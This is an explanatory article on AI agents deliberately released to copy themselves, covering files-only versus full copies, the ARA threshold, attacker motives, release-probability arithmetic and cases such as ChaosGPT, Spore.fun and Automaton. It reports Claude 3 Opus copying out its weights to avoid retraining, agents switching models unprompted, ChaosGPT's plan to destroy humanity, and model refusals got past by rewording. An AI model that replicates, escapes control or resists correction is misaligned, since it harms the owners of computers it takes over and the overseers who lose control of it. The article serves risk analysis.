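# Deliberately released self-replicating AI agents

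## What is a deliberately released self-replicating agent?

A deliberately released self-replicating agent is AI software that a person starts on purpose, intending it to copy itself onto other computers, find the money and machines it needs, and keep running with nobody in charge of it. It is built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces more text. A language model becomes an *agent* when it is connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web and move files, so that it can act on computers over many steps. People already use agents to write code and check in for flights. Researchers in AI safety and computer security have begun to study what would happen if someone gave an agent the job of keeping itself running.

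In the simplest scenario, a person downloads a capable model for free from a public website. They write a page of instructions telling it to pursue a lasting goal, such as earning cryptocurrency or spreading a political message, to stay running, and to copy itself where possible. They put the model and instructions on a rented server, add a little money, start the program and walk away. From then on the model makes every decision, including what to do when a hosting company closes an account. The person may regret this a week later, but they can't undo it if the agent has already copied itself to machines whose passwords they never knew.

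### The parts of an agent

The file that the person downloads holds the *model weights*, a very large set of numbers that make up the trained model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. A computer has to run the weights to produce output, a step called *inference*. For a model of that size, this takes two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models in the same experiments ran on a single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour.

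Qwen is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. A customer's software sends text over the internet and gets text back, so the provider can inspect the traffic and cut the customer off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either to someone running a downloaded copy.

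The remaining part is the *harness*, which consists of the program, instructions and memory files that turn a model into an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls it a scaffolding program and describes how it works. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out its next action. The harness carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to the running text and sends everything, including the goal, back to the model for the next step.

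An agent's goal can sit in an ordinary text file, separate from the model that acts on it, so either can be changed without changing the other. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that a testing lab had seen agents switch models by themselves.

### Full copies and files-only copies

Because the parts come apart, "the agent copied itself" can mean two quite different things.

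A *full copy* has its own weights and its own harness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses this standard in its definition of self-replication, which requires the agent to deploy a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, its application code and the supporting software they need to run. Air and colleagues describe the copies in their experiments as having no external dependencies once the transfer finishes. Those copies don't depend on other people's software, but a full copy still needs a machine with enough memory, and somebody has to own that machine and pay for its electricity.

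An agent can also make a full copy of itself without transferring its own weights. In a minority of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, though nobody had suggested this. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, also allows for both transferring and downloading the weights.

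A *files-only copy* is a copy of the harness alone, which still depends on a model that someone else runs. For example, the popular agent framework OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026, is free to download, and a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are more than two million times as large. At one gigabit per second, the weights would take around a quarter of an hour to transfer and the text files well under a second. To reproduce, such an agent must obtain a server, install the framework, copy its files over and start the program.

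Agents that replicate by copying only their files are called *personality self-replicators*, because they copy a character and a set of goals but not the model. The main argument for worrying about them is that they could well be the first self-replicating agents to become a practical nuisance, if any do. Copying a few text files is far easier than moving weights out of a well-guarded company. These agents can also run on the most capable proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't obtain.

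The weakness of such an agent is that each copy needs an account with a model provider and a way to pay for it, and the provider can refuse service. People who take the threat seriously answer that an agent can change providers or move to an open-weight model, which would bring it closer to being a full copy. They also tend to concede that the harm would be more like that of computer viruses (fraud, spam, stolen computing time) than a catastrophe.

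*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, also argues that, as in evolution, copies of a replicating system that are better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference will displace the others, whatever goal the first one had. This selection requires differences that copies pass on to their own copies. Text files that an agent edits as it runs would provide many such differences, while exact duplicates of the same weights and instructions would provide far fewer, so the argument seems stronger for files-only copies than for full ones. The argument is an analogy with biology and is not based on any observed population of agents.

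Some designs fall between the two kinds. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental program that hijacks machines on a closed test network. It installs the model on machines that have a GPU. Small devices get only the rest of the agent, which sends its queries to one of the hijacked GPUs. The copies on small devices therefore have no weights, but no company can stop them by refusing to serve the model. Together, the hijacked machines form a *botnet*, a network of devices that someone uses without their owners' consent, with its own AI service.

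### Where the idea came from

The concept under most of this work is *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA. The research organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed it in July 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues give its definition. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things without help:

- earn money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
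- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The last item separates ARA from an ordinary script, which stops at the first obstacle its programmer did not foresee. The agents of 2023 were far below the threshold and completed only the easiest of METR's test tasks.

METR deliberately set the ARA threshold so that a system can meet it without being able to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control. Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold to bound the risk even if the weights had been leaked or stolen, and they pointed out that malicious people could then train the model further to bring out any relevant ability it had. In 2023 they presented this as a contingency, but with an open-weight model, anyone can already download the weights and train them further.

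Other organisations defined the concept differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that Anthropic's version put more weight on offence, adding the exploitation of security flaws and the deception of humans to the accumulation of resources. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides autonomous replication into obtaining the weights, deploying onto new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. METR had set aside the first step. The Institute included it with a model in mind that extracts its own weights from a controlled environment, but the step is unnecessary when a person has already downloaded a public model.

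A releaser can also make the third item easier. Banks and cloud companies often run an *identity check* on new customers (called "know your customer" in the industry), and the Institute expected these checks to be a significant barrier for agents without a human helper. A person who releases an agent on purpose can be that helper, at least for the first account.

In 2024 METR moved from listing abilities to describing a scenario, which it called rogue replication. Air and colleagues summarise this threat model as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The term has since spread to writing about AI in business. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which advises organisations on deploying agents, uses it for an agent that becomes able to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, creating a self-sustaining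 population that no deploying organisation has consented to.

That definition fits a deliberate release rather badly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that outlives the task its owner gave it, and recommends controls that the owner would put in place, such as caps on spending and on the number of copies. If the owner wants the agent to outlive all supervision, nobody will set those caps. "Rogue" is also a slightly odd word for the agent in the opening scenario, since it is following its instructions.

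### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's *capability* to copy itself if it tries from its *propensity* to try. The distinction matters because most experiments in this field measure only capability. Kinniment and colleagues said they were testing their agents' capability, not their propensity. When a model refused a step, a human overseer edited the refusal into agreement so the run could continue. In one long run, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions.

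Evidence on whether agents are inclined to replicate themselves depends heavily on the circumstances that researchers set up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which agents balance the load on a computing service while an automated process keeps shrinking the services they have deployed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after being trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5 per cent. Air and colleagues also note that the AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, although measured capability rose from 5 to 60 per cent over that period.

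The AI Security Institute suggested in 2025 that the main barriers to replication in the wild might be models' limited abilities, not their motivation. But Air and colleagues, writing a year later with much more capable models, think current systems may still lack any persistent drive to replicate.

This dispute hardly matters for a deliberate release, because the human supplies the motive. A model with no tendency to copy itself could still be used, provided it can do the work and will follow the instruction. Even a well-designed safety test showing that a model never replicates unprompted therefore gives no reassurance about this scenario.

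A model may not meet the condition "will follow the instruction", because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In Air and colleagues' first round of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, while another model from the same family refused in none of 31. The refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the task could get past them. If the model is open-weight, further training can remove the refusals altogether. Refusals therefore hinder a casual user much more than someone with skill and patience.

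The person gives the instruction once, and every later copy must act on it too. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent gave each new replica the original prompt, which contained the human's goal, along with the weights and harness. A releaser can also set up the first server and test everything beforehand, but copies made after the person has left must find their own machines and solve their own problems. A release therefore removes the need for propensity, but it lowers the demand on capability only at the start.

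### Escape, release and ordinary worms

Public discussion of runaway AI has mostly concerned *escape*, in which a model gets out of its developer's control on its own initiative. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from deliberate deployment, and one that faces extra barriers. An escaping frontier model has to get its weights out of the company or somehow recreate them, and then find hardware to run them on, which for the most capable models may mean specialised infrastructure. They do not regard these barriers as permanent, since an escaped system might make do with a smaller model. The person in the opening scenario faces neither barrier but has to use a less capable model. In the same experiments, the best open-weight model completed the copying process in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 81 per cent for the best proprietary model when it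 was given open weights to copy.

AI systems can also end up where they should not be without any person or model intending it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security test in which Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner company, the internet was connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. This was not a release, since no one meant the models to run loose, and it was hardly an escape. Whether a release is deliberate depends on the intention of the person who launches the agent, and an outsider who finds a stray agent on a server may be unable to tell whether it was released, escaped or got there by accident.

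A *worm* is an older kind of self-replicating program that spreads from computer to computer without human action. Worms are usually released deliberately too, but they spread by breaking in, whereas an agent with money could in principle spread by renting servers like any other customer. A more important difference, which Guan and colleagues point out, is that every conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks chosen in advance by its author. Until now, fixing the flaws those attacks exploit has been enough to stop a worm. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, relied on a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. A worm with a language model inside can examine each machine, devise an attack for it, and try another if that fails, so fixing one flaw blocks only one route. It still needs some weakness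 to find, so careful maintenance keeps much of its value.

The old kind of worm is tiny and runs on almost anything, which gives it an advantage over an agent that carries a model. Such an agent needs a machine that can run the model, and Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. Zhou and Freeman expect that limit to loosen. They think small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes, though the number of copies would take days to double. If the doubling time were three days, a single copy would need about fifty days to become a hundred thousand. This assumes that the *removal rate*, the share of running copies that defenders disable in a given time, is zero.

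## Who would release one, and what harm could it do?

There is little direct evidence about who would want to release a self-replicating agent, but people have been releasing worms for decades. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, tried to establish the attackers' motives in 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Four attackers clearly wanted money, and two more may have. Two clearly wanted to damage a particular target, such as a country or company, and another two may have. Four may have wanted widespread destruction, though two of those may only have wanted to prove their skill. (A couple of attacks count under two motives.) In five cases the motive is unknown, but Halstead and Righetti doubt that it was money, because those worms gave their makers no obvious way to collect any.

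All of these motives could also apply to releasing agents. They differ in how much control the releaser would want to keep, and a deliberate release means giving up that control.

### Criminals and states

Criminals would release an agent to make money. Guan and colleagues point out that when a worm runs its model on hijacked machines, each new infection costs the attacker nothing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of AI systems that could pay their own running costs without human help, also lists profit for their creators as a reason to deploy them.

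Attackers who wanted money have often made little from software that spreads without limit. The Conficker worm infected about 10 million computers in 2008 and drew so much attention that the Ukrainian gang behind it never used it for a major attack. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, but the bitcoin addresses linked to it received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in the code and the payment system. By contrast, North Korean hackers stole $81 million in a targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. Halstead and Righetti give three reasons why a worm can be bad business for a gang. Wide damage brings international pressure on the police to act, the worm may infect computers in the country that shelters the gang, and negotiating ransoms with thousands of small victims costs more than negotiating with a few large ones.

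A sensible criminal would want an agent that takes orders and can be stopped. Such an agent would be dangerous, but its owner would still control it. A criminal who releases an agent and gives up control of it is either careless or content with whatever it happens to send back.

Air and colleagues suggest that states might use such agents to carry out offensive operations, evade sanctions, gather intelligence and keep access to hacked networks while defenders try to clean them. An agent seems well suited to the last of these because it could react to the clean-up without waiting for instructions.

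States have their own reasons not to release self-replicating agents. Russia designed the NotPetya worm of 2017 to damage Ukraine, but it also hit companies in Russia, and a substantial part of the roughly $10 billion in damage may have been accidental. Russia has not deployed a worm since. In practice, governments tolerate one another's spying but not destructive attacks. A spy who wants to stay in a network for years also has little use for software whose spread is easy to detect.

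### People who would give up control on purpose

Some experimenters would be attracted by the lack of control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests that someone might release an agent as an open-ended experiment, in the spirit of Bitcoin, the digital currency that no company runs, or GNU, the free-software project. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two technologies, calls such agents "unstoppable autonomous agents" and says they may hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. These experimenters might see little harm in what they were doing, and they need few resources. Air and colleagues note that every model that completed their replication test is publicly available, that the harnesses for the open-weight models are open-source, and that the two smaller successful models would fit on a high-end consumer graphics card.

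Other people might release an agent on principle. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues discuss accelerationism, an ideology that favours developing AI as fast as possible and opposes restrictions on it. They report that Google co-founder Larry Page has called AIs humanity's rightful heirs, and they quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, as writing that "succession to AI is inevitable". These are opinions about the long-term future, and holding one is very different from launching an agent that takes over strangers' computers. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to become attached to AI companions and to demand rights or autonomy for them. Someone who wants to free a particular companion seems more likely to release an agent, since they would have a specific one in mind and a reason to act soon.

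A few people might release a self-replicating agent because they want mass harm. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that someone might tell an AI to destroy humanity for the same reasons people commit other violence, such as anger at injustice, hatred, cult beliefs or psychosis. He argues that the damage such people do has been limited because they are rare and generally lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, but a powerful AI system that anyone could download and instruct in plain English would give these people the means, leaving only their rarity to limit the damage.

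*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, to bring about the end of the world. It also says that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3 per cent of the population. Nearly all of those people never attempt mass murder, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would. Still, within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, somebody gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, though Bengio says it was a joke.

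### The chance that somebody does it

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that when many people are able to do something dangerous, the least cautious of them decides whether it happens. A simple calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose that N people are able to release a self-replicating agent, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one release is

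1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 100,000 and p = 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one release in a year is about 86 per cent. There would be two releases a year on average, even though almost everyone released nothing.

These numbers are only an illustration. For comparison, Halstead and Righetti estimated the chance that, within a year, at least one attacker of a given type would be willing to launch a data-destroying worm if able to. They also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records the same question.

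| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

They estimate that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. If there are 100,000, an 85 per cent chance that at least one is willing corresponds to a p of about 1 in 53,000, almost the same as in the example. If there are only 10,000, the same chance corresponds to a p of about 1 in 5,300. For the roughly one million hobbyists, a 99 per cent chance that at least one is willing corresponds to a p of about 1 in 217,000.

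This agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence. Only four experts and 13 forecasters answered, and the question was about destructive worms, not agents. The estimates for a team of ten run from 4 to 90 per cent, which shows how little anyone knows about organised groups. Halstead and Righetti chose low figures for groups mainly because there are so few historical cases. They are much more confident about individuals, because amateurs launched many worms between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easy. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 took about two person-weeks to write and infected about 50 million systems. Email filters and regular software updates then made launching a worm much harder, and the amateurs stopped, though they were probably just as willing.

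The guess about p matters a great deal because, when p is small, the chance of a release depends almost entirely on N times p, the expected number of releases. If p is 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, the chance of a release in a given year falls from 86 to 18 per cent. At 1 in 5 million it is 2 per cent. Nobody can tell these values apart by studying the public, because almost nobody would release an agent at any of them. The risk also accumulates, so even at 1 in 500,000 a year, the chance of at least one release within five years is 63 per cent.

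Differences between people have little effect on the total risk. A hundred fanatics with a 1 in 50 chance each would produce almost the same result as 100,000 people with a 1 in 50,000 chance each. It matters more whether their decisions are independent, and they surely aren't, because a new model, a frightening news story or a wave of arrests would move many people in the same direction at once. Suppose p is 1 in 25,000 in half of all years and zero in the other half. The average p is still 1 in 50,000, but the chance of a release in a given year drops from 86 to 49 per cent, because the releases are concentrated in half of the years. Uncertainty about p has the same effect, so putting a best guess into the formula makes a release look more likely than it is.

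The formula also gives only the chance that someone releases an agent, and most releases might fail. The agent might crash, run out of money or lose its only server on the first day. If one release in twenty establishes a lasting population, the 86 per cent chance of a release means about a 10 per cent chance of a lasting population. Halstead and Righetti allow for this by multiplying willingness by capability for each type of attacker, then combining the types with the same at-least-one formula. They write that, with hindsight, a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

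Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a later post, separates the steps further. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford;
- B: if so, someone will intentionally instruct it to do something catastrophic;
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself;
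- D: existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The many-actors argument affects only the middle term. Even if someone is certain to give the instruction, a reader who puts P(A) at 50 per cent and P(D) at 90 per cent would estimate the risk at 5 per cent. Differing views about defences can therefore change the estimate by a factor of ten or more, even among people who agree on how likely someone is to give the instruction.

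Bengio adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. In the example above, if only 100 people were able to release one, the yearly chance of a release would fall from 86 to 0.2 per cent. This can't be done for models people have already downloaded.

### From stolen computing to weapons

The mildest harm comes from the copying itself, because the owners of hijacked machines pay for the computing. Worms with no destructive function have caused serious disruption by filling networks with their own traffic. SQL Slammer did this in 2003 from about 75,000 systems, and Sasser in 2004 from at least half a million. An agent with a harmless goal, such as writing poetry forever, could do the same kind of damage.

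The obvious ways for a criminal's agent to raise money are fraud, spam and extortion. A botnet can also knock websites offline by flooding them with requests, as the makers of Storm Worm did to anti-spam services in 2007. Theft of secrets may be worse, but the damage is hard to estimate in money.

Attacks that destroy data cause much greater losses. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that a worst-case version of either could have caused about $100 billion. An accidental off switch halted WannaCry after seven hours. In their survey, they also asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare, powerful attack code that such worms need. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected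 yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures cover worms that people build with AI's help. Halstead and Righetti did not study worms that rewrite themselves after release, though they think those deserve research and might become a danger sooner.

Physical sabotage is harder still, and few releasers could match the operation behind Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. That operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including human intelligence and tests on mock centrifuges.

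The most severe harm would be help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats engineered pandemics as the gravest case, because a pathogen also copies itself and can spread around the world before a defence is ready. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and access to create new pathogens, and argues that AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude, so the many-actors argument applies here too.

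It is less clear what self-replication adds here. A terrorist who wants a model's advice can run the model at home, without releasing anything. But nobody could withdraw a released agent, and it might continue the project after the person who released it had lost interest or gone to prison. It would still need people to do the laboratory work, because it has no body. Bengio argues that an AI could persuade or pay them, and that organised criminals might carry out well-paid tasks without knowing they were working for a machine.

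The size of the harm depends on the agent's goal, the model's ability and the number of copies, but each factor matters more for some harms than for others. Stolen computing and network traffic grow with the number of copies, even if each copy has little ability. Weapons work depends on ability, so one brilliant copy would be more dangerous than a million mediocre ones. The goal determines whether the agent attempts such work at all. The goal matters less for milder harms, because agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls this tendency instrumental convergence. For example, an agent told to earn money and an agent told to spread a religion would both seek more servers.

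### The Rogue Replication Timeline

One forecast puts numbers on both goals and copies. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variation on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, and imagines a growing population of loose agents. It has about 100,000 instances, or running copies, by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. It sorts them into four categories:

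- income, 70 per cent;
- cyberwarfare, 20 per cent;
- miscellaneous, 7 per cent;
- destructive, 3 per cent.

In November 2026 that would mean about 3,000 destructive copies, and in early 2027 about 30,000. The order is plausible, but the history of worms suggests a larger destructive share, since up to a quarter of the major attacks may have aimed at widespread damage. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the timeline counts copies rather than attacks, and one successful launch could account for all 3,000 destructive copies. Destructive agents could also make up a larger share of releases than of survivors, because an agent that quietly earns money may last longer than one that wrecks the machines it runs on.

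November 2026 has passed, and nothing made public by the start of December points to a loose population near 100,000. In mid-October, Zhou and Freeman still described small self-replicating models as a near-future development. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their usual rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators carrying their own weights might become possible soon afterwards. On that evidence, the timeline's dates for full copies were too early.

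The cost of hardware helps explain why. Running 100,000 full copies of even a small model, each on one GPU rented at $1 to $2 an hour, would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day. Agents that stole computing power would avoid this cost, but Air and colleagues think that finding enough vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Files-only copies need no GPU and could in principle reach such numbers sooner, but only if model providers kept giving them access.

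Other forecasts may have made the opposite mistake and put the dates too late. Before 2026, the median expert in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers that powerful attack code in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Then Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks, and Halstead and Righetti now say that both dates look conservative. They don't think AI had reached that threshold when they wrote, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. The ability seems to be coming sooner than the specialists expected, but the population in the timeline has not appeared, so predicting one from the other could easily lead to a wrong forecast.

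### A computer virus or a threat to survival?

Many people who expect someone to release an agent think the first ones will be like computer viruses, costly and annoying but very unlikely to threaten human survival. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins argues that a model as powerful as Mythos can't currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He worries more about attackers using agents to speed up familiar kinds of crime than about a model roaming the internet like an organism.

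There are good reasons to think societies could recover from the damage. The models that can most easily spread are small or openly available, and defenders can use better ones. A worm that did $100 billion of damage would be comparable to a very bad hurricane season, which societies recover from. Defenders also learn from attacks. After the worms of the early 2000s, Microsoft made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5 to 90 per cent. A clumsy first replicator might do some good by prompting a similar effort.

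*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls the possible harms of fully autonomous agents severe. In June 2026 it also said that agents could not yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, but Air and colleagues had shown a model spreading across rented servers on three continents a month earlier. Still, an agent that can hijack a poorly defended test server is far less capable than one that can threaten humanity, and Bengio wrote in 2023 that AI was not yet powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions.

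Bengio worries about what happens as models improve, where the comparison with computer viruses is weakest. An ordinary worm gains new abilities only if a person writes an update for it. A loose agent could replace its own model whenever someone publishes a better one, without its releaser's help, so a population that began as a nuisance might become more harmful. Defenders would have the new models too, probably earlier. Bengio accepts that safe AI systems could help stop rogue ones, but he doesn't want to rely on them because he fears that a sudden jump in ability could put one system far ahead of everything available to stop it. The virus comparison could hold for a long time if progress is gradual, but it could fail quickly if progress comes in jumps, and agents already running on many machines could benefit from those jumps.

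## Has anyone released such an agent already?

Several people have put agents on the open internet and left them to fend for themselves, and in one project the agents had offspring. But there is no public record of an agent that kept running after its launcher tried to shut it down. The known cases range from a joke to serious research, and four questions help to compare them:

- Did somebody launch the agent on purpose, intending it to run without human direction?
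- Did it make working copies of itself?
- Did it pay its running costs with money it had earned?
- Did it keep running after its launcher tried to stop it, or after someone asked the launcher to?

### ChaosGPT (2023)

The first attempt that attracted wide attention was ChaosGPT, which Bengio called a joke. On 5 April 2023, a YouTube channel of the same name posted a video of it at work. Its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, according to Know Your Meme. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the agent as a modified version of Auto-GPT, an early harness, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

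ChaosGPT took its mission literally but made no progress. Futurism printed one of its plans, which was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them, and work out how to fit them into its long-term strategy. It also sent tweets and tried unsuccessfully to recruit other AI tools. There is no sign that it copied itself or earned anything. It is unclear what stopped it, but OpenAI ran the model and could have ended the experiment by closing one account.

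### Truth Terminal and tee_hee_he (2024)

The next agents to get attention had money. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, usually called Truth Terminal, which the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art. It posted absurd and provocative messages on X (formerly Twitter), where it asked for funding and got $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A *memecoin* (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble) associated with the agent reached a peak valuation of $1 billion in December 2024. Truth Terminal did not reproduce, and a gift to a famous agent doesn't show that an agent can earn enough to pay its own expenses.

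In an experiment called *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the AI company Nous Research gave an agent an X account that the agent's developers could not enter. The agent ran inside a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. Nous Research required that the account's password be created inside the TEE and stay there, and that the developers be unable to reset it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes the agent, tee_hee_he, as holding the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet in the same way. The arrangement had a time limit, after which the credentials could be released.

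This was a real but narrow surrender of control while it lasted. A TEE prevents the owner of a machine from reading the agent's secrets or impersonating it, but the owner can still switch the machine off.

### Spore.fun (December 2024)

Spore.fun was the first of these projects in which agents reproduced. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing inside TEEs, launched it on 25 December 2024. They called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong followed it for four months, collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

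All the agents had the same instructions. Each issued its own memecoin, promoted it on X, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If traders pushed the coin's total value to $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If they didn't within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and send any remaining money to a common fund. To reproduce, an agent created a wallet and a new coin for the child and passed on a file of settings with random changes, for example to how often the child would post.

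All the agents used the same language model and ran on Phala's machines, so the children were much closer to files-only copies than to full ones. The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six members, four and one, for a total of 13 offspring. A population grows only if its members leave more than one successor each on average. Here the average rose from two to three, then fell to about 0.7, 0.25 and finally zero. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive. Its wallet held about $114,000, and its coin had a market value of $1.1 million.

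The main threat to the agents came from automated traders called snipers, which watched the wallets that paid for new agents and bought up each child's coin the moment it appeared, leaving none for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect the children. Hu and Rong judge that these patches were crucial to the survival of later generations, although Phala advertises the project as evolution "without human intervention". The developers also had a kill switch that could shut down any agent, and X could have stopped all of them from posting by enforcing its rules on automated accounts.

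Whether the agents funded themselves depends on what counts as earning. They received real money, and Hu and Rong report that the self-funding mechanism worked as designed. But the money came from people betting that others would later pay more for the same coin. That kind of demand depends heavily on fashion, and the child agents died when it faded. The $500,000 threshold applied to the price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins, so an agent could meet it with far less than that in its wallet.

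Spore.fun provides a little evidence on whether copies of an agent come to differ from one another. Adam and Eve began with identical code. Within about two weeks, Adam was posting that he wanted no human-designed features in his offspring, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different conversations stored in the two agents' memories, not to any real intention. Memory also made the agents vulnerable to trolls, who could get an agent to use an insult by repeating it often enough. So agents that share a model can quickly come to differ. Evolution also requires that the differences affect which agents survive, and 13 offspring whose survival depended on a memecoin craze are too few to show that. Hu and Rong say the run did not achieve the open-ended evolution its makers hoped for.

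### Automaton (February 2026)

The project most like a deliberate release is Automaton, by the entrepreneur Sigil Wen. The documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton* describes a program that pays its own costs, copies itself and improves over time, all "without needing a human". The code is free for anyone to download, alter and run.

The person who launches an automaton gives it a name and a founding instruction, so automatons don't all share one goal. The program then creates a cryptocurrency wallet and starts work. It rents its server and its model through Conway Cloud, which offers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and at zero it stops. A successful automaton is supposed to rent another server for a child, put money in the child's wallet, write it a new founding instruction and leave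 it to run. Since the models stay with their providers, this too is files-only copying.

Every automaton carries a short constitution, which it may not edit and must pass on to its children. The first law forbids harming people, stealing, deceiving and breaking into other systems, and requires the agent to accept death rather than break this law. The launcher keeps the right to inspect every change the agent makes to itself. These rules could well restrain an automaton if its launcher wants them to, but the licence allows anyone to change the code, so a launcher can delete them before starting the program.

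Conway Research's documentation describes what the software should do but gives no results. The best account of what happened is an interview with Wen on 19 February 2026, which survives in a summary, TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Wen said that thousands of automatons were running and regularly checking for new versions of the code. If that is true, the software was popular, but the figure doesn't show how many automatons had reproduced, because an update check looks the same whether a person or another automaton installed the program.

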